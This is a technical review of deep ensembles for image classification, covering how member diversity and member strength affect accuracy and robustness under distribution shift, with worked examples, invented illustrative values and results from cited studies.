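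Suppose a network uses two reliable cues and three spurious ones, and each spurious cue votes for each of two wrong classes with probability 0.3. The network is wrong if all three spurious cues vote for the same wrong class, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4%. If two vote for one wrong class and the third for the other, which happens 16.2% of the time, there is a two-way tie and the network guesses wrong half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 100 − 5.4 − 8.1 = 86.5%. A second network with five entirely different cues has the same accuracy, but averaging the two combines ten votes and raises accuracy to 97.3%. Lin and colleagues got 86.6% and 97.4% in simulations. (Their printed formula for a single network gives 91.9%, which must be a mistake.) When the two networks shared one reliable and one spurious cue, the average reached only 94.0%, and if they shared all their cues, averaging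 would not improve accuracy at all.

For larger numbers of cues, accuracy under shift rises with

[(1 − p) × spurious cues + reliable cues] / √(spurious cues)

The numerator is the true class's expected lead, and the denominator reflects how much that lead varies by chance. Adding a second network with the same number of cues of each kind, none of them shared, doubles the numerator but multiplies the denominator by only √2, so the ratio rises. However, a second network that adds too few reliable cues can lower the ratio. For example, a network with 5 reliable and 20 spurious cues, again with p = 0.9, has a ratio of 7/√20 = 1.57. Adding a network with 20 new spurious cues and no reliable ones lowers it to 9/√40 = 1.42.

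In this model, every network is almost perfect on the training distribution, so averaging their predictions barely helps there. It can add over ten points under shift, a benefit that testing on ordinary images would not reveal.

### One spurious cue or thirty-two

Lin and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In the training images, each patch's colour matches the digit perfectly. In the test images, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. In a second dataset, all the patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious cue. The members were small networks that differed only in their initial weights. With p = 0.8, the accuracies were:

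| Members | 32 independent patches | One shared colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

In the last column, accuracy is almost exactly 28%, the share of images whose colour still matches the digit (20% where the colour stays the same and 8% where a randomly chosen colour happens to match). The networks seem to have classified the images by colour alone. Adding members didn't help because each new one did the same.

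With 32 patches, different initial weights were enough to make networks rely on different patches, and averaging 16 networks gained over 15 points. The networks still left much of the patches' information unused, since by a rough calculation a majority vote of all 32 patches would be right about 90% of the time. Other sources of diversity might help use more of it, but these experiments didn't try any.

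The gain for two members rose and then fell as the shift got worse. It was about 2 points at p = 0.5, 7 at p = 0.7 and 3 at p = 0.9. When nearly all the colours are random, the other network's patches are little better than a network's own.

These images were built to fit the theory, with cues that fail independently. In real photographs, several cues may fail together. Moving a camera from a desert to a city changes both the background and the light, so an ensemble member that relies on the background and one that relies on the light would still fail together.

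### A natural example that combines weights

There is some evidence of the same effect in real photographs. Lin and colleagues examined a method that averages the weights of two networks, one being CLIP used zero-shot and the other the same CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 81.3% | 53.8% |
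| Average of the two | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Average, with less confident fine-tuning | 81.6% | 64.9% |

The average of the two networks was only 0.4 points above the better one on ImageNet but 4.9 points above the better one under shift. It was right on many shifted images that both networks got wrong. In each dataset, both networks were right and the average was wrong on only about 0.5% of images.

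The last row uses label smoothing and mixup to keep the fine-tuned network from becoming overconfident and dominating the average. Much of the improvement seems to come from this lower confidence, because scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned network worked nearly as well. Kumar and colleagues addressed the same problem by calibrating a standard and a robust model before averaging their predictions.

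The example is limited evidence about ensembles, partly because it combines weights instead of predictions. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so some of the corrected images may have nothing to do with diverse cues. Zero-shot CLIP is also unusually robust for its ImageNet accuracy, so part of the average's robustness comes from that one member.

### The covariance argument

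Ramé and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without saying which cues a network uses. As the first section explained, they divide an ensemble's expected squared error into bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M. Here are some invented values for five members:

| | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | One network's error | Five networks' error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 27% |
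| Unusual images, same labels | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.170 | 0.122 | 28% |
| A spurious cue reverses | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.340 | 0.324 | 5% |

In the second row, variance, covariance and the absolute gain from averaging are all three times as high as on ordinary images. If more varied members halved the covariance in that row to 0.03, the error would fall by 42% to 0.098. In the third row, the same change would make little difference because nearly all the error is bias.

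Varying the architecture or the pretraining is an attempt to lower the covariance between ensemble members, but low covariance on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low covariance on shifted data, where it matters. Ramé and colleagues found that accuracy gains grew with diversity on OfficeHome, a dataset of household objects in four visual styles. They measured both on a style unseen in training, so the result doesn't show that one can identify such diversity beforehand.

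Distribution shift can add bias in two ways. The correct answer can change for images that look like training images, or the test set can include images unlike any in the training data, on which all the networks may be wrong in the same way. So averaging may not remove all of the new error, even when the labelling rule stays the same.

For natural shifts, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained ResNet-50 twenty times with different hyperparameters and tested on unseen domains:

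| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run on validation data | 85.5% | 77.6% | 67.4% | 48.3% | 44.1% | 64.6% |
| Average of 20 predictions | 88.0% | 78.7% | 70.5% | 51.0% | 47.4% | 67.1% |

Averaging helped on all five datasets. An earlier paper's six-seed ensemble had a mean of 66.8%, so the varied settings and the 14 extra members together added at most 0.3 points.

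The result was quite different in the ColoredMNIST test domain where the relation between colour and label reverses. A single network scored 10.3% and the ensemble of 20 scored 9.9%, while random guessing would score 50%. Two methods designed to make networks ignore unstable cues reached about 59%, but only when the researchers used data from the test domain to choose among the trained models. With ordinary validation data, both methods also scored about 10%.

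Lin and colleagues say that ensembles can reduce failures caused by bias, which seems to contradict this mostly because they define bias differently. They call any reliance on a spurious cue a bias, whereas Ramé and colleagues use the word only for the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. If different runs produce models that rely on different cues, much of the resulting error is variance by the second definition, and averaging reduces it. Both groups agree that averaging cannot help if every model relies on the same cue.

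### Do the two cases conflict?

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Ramé and colleagues compare an ensemble with its own members, while Abe and colleagues compare it with a single network that is equally good on ordinary images. In the second row of the covariance table, the ensemble removes three times as much error as it does on ordinary images, but almost the same share of the total error. If a better single network also removed the same share in both settings, the ensemble would fall exactly on the single-network line.

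Lin and colleagues' argument makes a testable prediction, which would fail if members often made confident mistakes towards different classes under shift. They would then disagree more than their own uncertainty suggests. For example, if two members each assign probability 0.9 to a different class in a two-class problem, their average uncertainty is only 0.18 but their variance is 0.32. Abe and colleagues looked for this extra variance and found almost none on the new test sets or CINIC-10. On shifts like these, members trained on the same data probably rely on similar cues, or are at least unsure when their cues fail.

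That conclusion may not extend to other ensembles. The ImageNet pool consisted of standard models, and in the collection they came from, "standard" means trained on ImageNet alone with no special attempt at robustness. The pool included no model like CLIP, which makes very different errors because it was trained on different data. If every model in a pool lies on one line, it is not surprising that random mixtures of them do too.

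The random choice of members also matters. The evolved architectures of Zaidi and colleagues had a much larger lead on severely corrupted images than on clean ones, which looks like effective robustness, but Zaidi and colleagues had selected them using corrupted validation images. Random mixtures of standard networks therefore show the effect of diversity by itself, and a well-chosen ensemble may do better.

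The kind of shift also differs. The coloured digits are designed to reverse a cue that the networks had learned to rely on, unlike the new photographs, CINIC-10 and corruption. The outcome on the coloured digits depended on whether the ensemble members had other cues to use.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that ensembles help under covariate shift, where the images change but the labelling rule doesn't. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reviews experiments in which ensembles consistently beat single learners, with or without other methods to improve robustness. Abe and colleagues' ensembles also beat their own members under shift.

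*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that one larger network is just as good. Yunis joined the features of separately trained image networks and fitted a linear classifier to them. On shifted data, this classifier was much more accurate than one fitted to the features of a single network with more parameters. The separate networks must have learned useful information that the large one had not. However, it is easier to exploit that information by fitting a new classifier to the features than by averaging predictions, the method Abe and colleagues tested. Yunis also tried several ways of forcing language models to differ more, and none gave a lower loss on shifted text than an ordinary ensemble of separately trained models.

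How members are combined can also affect robustness. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) combines a fixed set of pretrained models in a way that accounts for possible shifts. Its method outperformed standard ways of combining models on a range of tasks, most clearly under severe shift. Because the set of models is fixed, this result doesn't show which source of diversity produced the most useful models.

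The newest evidence on spurious correlations comes from subpopulation shift, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate waterbirds with water does badly on the few that stand on land. Researchers therefore often report a classifier's accuracy on its worst group.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares two kinds of ensemble on this measure. The first averages linear classifiers, each trained independently on a random, group-balanced subset of the data. Using more of these classifiers gave about the same accuracy as an existing method that uses only three. The second classifies images by their similarity to learned examples of each class, called prototypes, and encourages its members to use different prototypes. It improved steadily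 as members were added and did better than the first on every dataset. Part of its lead may come from the prototypes themselves rather than from diversity, since the two ensembles also use different types of classifier. But the first ensemble's result is consistent with the coloured-digit results, where adding members didn't help when they had all learned the same cue.

Shared cues can also make the problem hard to detect from the models' own outputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled shifted data. They failed on subpopulation datasets with strong spurious correlations. The same kinds of algorithm worked when the subpopulations were the seven classes of PACS, with no such correlation. One based on agreement ranked models nearly correctly in six of the classes, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.92, and less well in the seventh, at 0.68.

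## Is it better to seek more diverse members or stronger ones?

For the large networks that most people use, picking stronger ensemble members helps more than making members disagree more, even though strong members agree more with each other. Members that learn the same cues can fail together. Increasing their disagreement often helps when the networks are small, but it tends to make ensembles of large networks worse. The evidence covers a few kinds of shift, and most of it does not compare ensembles at equal compute.

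An ensemble's loss is its average member's loss minus the Jensen gap, so making the members more diverse pays off only if it raises the gap by more than it raises the average loss. Here are some invented values:

| | Average member's loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| More diversity, small cost to members | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| More diversity, larger cost to members | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
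| Stronger members | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The best ensemble in the table is also the least diverse.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

Abe and colleagues tested the direct approach in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). They trained the members of each ensemble together and added a term to the loss:

training loss = average member loss − s × Jensen gap

Ordinary training has s = 0. A positive s rewards diversity and a negative s penalises it. At s = 1, the right-hand side is the ensemble's own loss, which seems like the ideal objective. Above 1, the objective has no lower bound, because one member can make the gap grow without limit by pushing its probability for the true class towards zero.

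Three other versions each replaced the gap with a different measure of diversity. One measure was based on the variance of the probabilities that members give to the true class. The other two measured how far the members' whole predictions diverge.

They trained 574 ensembles in this way, nearly all with four members, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. The small networks were LeNet and ResNet-8, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-10. Where they had enough repeated runs, they counted a result as a change only if it was more than two standard errors from an ordinary ensemble's accuracy.

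| | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity rewarded | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Large networks, diversity rewarded | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Small networks, diversity penalised | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Large networks, diversity penalised | 24% | 50% | 26% |

(One of the paper's appendix tables gives 78% instead of 73% for the first figure.)

Each case is one combination of network, dataset, diversity measure and strength s, so the percentages depend on which strengths the researchers tried. An engineer would drop some of the harmful settings after checking the validation score, so the 61% is not the chance that a well-tuned reward does harm. But only 10% of cases improved, so an engineer would have had few helpful settings to choose from.

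The choice of diversity measure mattered for small networks. Rewarding variance improved all 20 of the small-network ensembles that used it, while one of the divergence measures improved 10 out of 23 and worsened 11. For large networks, each of the four measures did harm in at least half of the cases.

On full ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy. A reward of s = 0.5 lowered this to 71.1% and s = 0.9 to 70.2%, while a small penalty (s = −0.1) gave 71.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so only the drop at s = 0.9 looks large enough to be meaningful.

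### Why large networks lose

Large networks are right and confident on most images, and on such images there is no room for useful disagreement. The next table shows what happens when two members that agreed are made to differ:

| | Probabilities for the true class | Average member's loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy image, before | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
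| Easy image, after | 0.98 and 0.70 | 0.188 | 0.014 | 0.174 |
| Hard image, before | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Hard image, after | 0.70 and 0.10 | 1.330 | 0.413 | 0.916 |

Members can disagree on the hard image without hurting the ensemble, because the probability one gives the correct class can rise as the other's falls. On the easy image, neither probability can rise much above 0.98, so the members can disagree only if one gets worse. Easy images are common on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 networks make about 55% of their predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those are right.

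A reward for disagreement can do harm because it also affects images that the ensemble would otherwise classify correctly, and nobody can identify those in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the rewarded members disagreed most. That share grew as the reward got stronger. The same was true of small networks, but they have more wrong or hesitant predictions that disagreement can improve.

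If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when outputs have no upper limit. Networks trained with squared error can overshoot the target as well as undershoot it, so two members can differ while their average stays the same. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles of large networks trained this way. Label smoothing, which makes networks less confident, reduced the harm to ordinary classifiers but did not reverse the trend.

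It is less clear why penalising diversity does so little damage to large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces variation between training runs, much as making the networks larger does, but they do not test this.

The CIFAR-10 comparison showed the same pattern when repeated on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. That shift is mild, and large networks still get most of the images right. At corruption severity 5, a ResNet-18 may get over 40% of images wrong, so there are many more errors that disagreement could correct. But many of those wrong predictions are confident, and rewarding disagreement on clean training images need not produce it where it would be useful. The paper's corruption tests do not include the ensembles trained with this reward, so whether it helps on corrupted images remains open.

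Rewarding disagreement on a second dataset avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't penalize confident predictions on the training images. In a review of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues found significant gains only for small networks or when researchers used extra data. D-BAT, which uses extra data, raised accuracy by about 1% on five of six datasets and by somewhat under 10% on the sixth.

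### Diversity that doesn't weaken the members

Mixing architectures can make members more diverse without making any of them worse. To test how much this helps, Abe and colleagues used 304 independently trained networks. They formed 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks picked at random from a group of similar quality. For comparison, they had 22 single-architecture ensembles for CIFAR-10 and only three for ImageNet.

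When the average member was equally good, the mixed ensembles generally had a slightly lower loss. But this advantage shrank as the members improved, and it was much smaller than the gain from using better members. The ensembles with the lowest loss mostly had the strongest members, and their Jensen gaps were small. Plots for CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C show the same pattern, including under heavy noise at severity 5.

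The best ensembles have low diversity partly because an ensemble's loss can't be negative, so the Jensen gap can't exceed the members' average loss. Four networks with an average loss of 0.2, for example, can't have a gap above 0.2, however differently they work. Their low diversity therefore means that averaging has little loss left to remove, though the members may still make different mistakes.

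The plots for shifted data also show the members' strength on that data, but someone choosing members in advance has only their scores on ordinary images. As the previous section explained, those scores predict performance well on new photographs like ImageNetV2 and less well under severe corruption. The strongest members are therefore easier to pick for a mild shift than for a severe one.

The trade-off between strength and diversity changes with the size of the networks. Abe and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 from a sixteenth of the usual number of channels to four times as many. Wider networks always made better ensembles. Up to a certain width, the ensembles also became more diverse. Beyond it, they became less diverse and improved only because their members did. For simpler classifiers trained on handwritten digits, this turning point came when a single classifier was large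 enough to fit all its training data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, never reached such a point in their tests, and the best forest was also the most diverse.

This may help explain why, in the smaller search space of Zaidi and colleagues, weaker but more varied members did better than stronger seeds on a hard version of ImageNet but worse on clean CIFAR-10. In the larger DARTS space, however, weaker evolved members did better on clean CIFAR-10 too.

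### What the searches cost

An ensemble of M equally large networks needs M times the compute of one network to process each image. This is true whether the members differ in their hyperparameters or only in their random seeds. Varying the hyperparameters does require extra compute for training, and the amount depends on which models have already been trained.

In their experiments with residual networks, Wenzel and colleagues trained 100 networks in a random search over hyperparameters. Their four-member ensemble with varied hyperparameters needed up to 12 more, because they trained each of the four chosen settings with three new seeds. The seed ensemble used the best setting from the same search, so it needed about 104 networks in all. Varying the hyperparameters therefore took up to 112 networks, only about 8% more. Someone who already has a good setting can train a four-member seed ensemble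 in four runs, whereas varying the hyperparameters this way would still take up to 112.

Architecture search takes even more compute. Zaidi and colleagues trained 400 networks for each CIFAR dataset, which took 267 GPU hours, and usually 200 for Tiny ImageNet, which took 600 GPU hours. Training ten seeds of the published DARTS design on CIFAR-10 takes under seven GPU hours, a fortieth of the time. With the extra training, they gained about half a point of accuracy on clean images and over five points at corruption severity 5, where they used corrupted validation images to help select the networks.

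The effort spent on the evolutionary search could have gone into better networks instead. To keep the search manageable, the study used small networks and trained them on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Its ensemble of ten evolved designs had an error of 9.4% on clean CIFAR-10, while a single ResNet-18 in the BatchEnsemble study by Zamyatin and colleagues had an error of 5.9%. At corruption severity 5, however, the ResNet-18's error was 44.2%, compared with 37.4% for the evolved ensemble. The two studies may not have mixed the corruptions in the same way, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that a network stronger on clean images can be weaker on badly corrupted ones.

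### Which comparisons use equal budgets

Few published comparisons match both the number of training runs and the way the members were chosen:

| Comparison | Runs for the varied ensemble | Runs for the seed ensemble | Members in each | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, residual networks | Up to 112 | About 104 | 4 | Only the varied members were selected |
| Zaidi and colleagues, CIFAR, best design from random search | 400 | 410 | 10 | Only the varied members were selected |
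| Zaidi and colleagues, CIFAR, DARTS design | 400 | 10, plus the original DARTS search | 10 | Training runs and selection |
| Zaidi and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, seeds selected too | 400 | 400 | 10 | Only the source of diversity |

The last row is the fairest comparison, and the varied architectures still did better there, as described in the section on architectures. Wenzel and colleagues also ran a test with 70 networks on each side, but both sides varied the hyperparameters, so it compares two ways of building an ensemble with varied hyperparameters rather than comparing varied hyperparameters with varied seeds.

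None of these rows includes one larger network. A convolutional network of double width takes about as much compute as four of the original, since each layer has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. The wide network that matched four ResNet-18s in the previous section was chosen for equal accuracy rather than equal compute. The comparison between strong and diverse members doesn't equalize compute either, because every ensemble has four members but their size varies. It shows that four strong networks beat four weaker and more varied ones, but not whether they would beat as many weaker ones as the same compute could run.

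Sharing weights between members is a cheaper option. Wenzel and colleagues adapted BatchEnsemble so that each member has its own hyperparameters, which the method tunes during a single training run. They call this a hyper-batch ensemble. For Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.1% | 0.811 |
| Average member of the hyper-batch ensemble | 78.8% | 0.904 |
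| Hyper-batch ensemble of four | 82.0% | 0.678 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble of four | 82.8% | 0.652 |

The hyper-batch members are individually worse than an ordinary network, but a Jensen gap of 0.226 more than offsets this. The ensemble stores 73 million parameters, about half as many as four separate networks, and took 10.8 hours to train, compared with 4.6 for plain BatchEnsemble. An ordinary seed ensemble of four had a lower NLL of 0.661, so the method saves compute but does not improve on separate training. With the smaller ResNet-20, the gain over a single network was slight.

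### When the models already exist

Public pretrained models remove most of the computation from a search. Abe and colleagues formed 427 ensembles from existing ImageNet networks, which required no new training. Someone with a new task still has to fine-tune the models, but can first screen the backbones with little compute, as Mustafa and colleagues did.

Free pretrained models make it easier to get stronger members as well as more diverse ones. An engineer who once had to choose between a compute-heavy search and a few more seeds can now download a better backbone, and most of the remaining compute goes to running the models on every image.

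A small medical example lets us compare the options. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, 2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained backbones to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, with three seeds each. For six of the backbones, they also averaged the three seeds' predictions. The scores below are average precision, which is 1 when every pneumonia image ranks above every normal one. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that averaging closed.

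| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | One network | Three seeds averaged | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 | 0.9834 | 0.9865 | 19% |
| Swin-T | 27.5 | 0.9750 | 0.9798 | 19% |
| VGG-16 | 134.3 | 0.9660 | 0.9650 | −3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.9599 | 0.9631 | 8% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.9305 | 0.9448 | 21% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 0.9213 | 0.9344 | 17% |

Averaging seeds helped the two weakest backbones most, adding 0.014 and 0.013, compared with at most 0.005 for the others. Relative to their room for improvement, though, the two strongest backbones gained about as much. Using a better backbone helped more than adding seeds. One ResNet-50 beat the average of three ResNet-18s, although the three together have over 40% more parameters.

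The test set has only 618 images, so the smallest differences are probably noise. It also isn't strictly in-distribution. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training images from test images, and it ranked a random pair (one of each) correctly about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For normal X-rays, this rose to 90%. They can't say what differs, so we can't use the result to predict what happens under any particular kind of shift.

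According to one study of pneumonia image classification, the choice among pretrained backbones hardly matters, with a range of 0.026 in AUROC (the chance that a random pneumonia image scores higher than a random normal one). However, the study's table gives values from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. Fine-tuning the whole backbone instead of only its final classifier changed AUROC by 0.044 on average. Both choices deserve attention before running several models.

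An ensemble of good models may also perform little better than its best member, as the 2026 brain-tumour study and Chen's 2026 study of language models both found.

However, a second model can help without doubling the compute. In unequal pairs tested by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, a partner with a tenth of the large network's compute was enough. For someone already running the strongest model their budget allows, a small partner adds diversity with much less compute than a second copy would. The study did not test whether using that extra tenth on a slightly larger single model would have helped as much.
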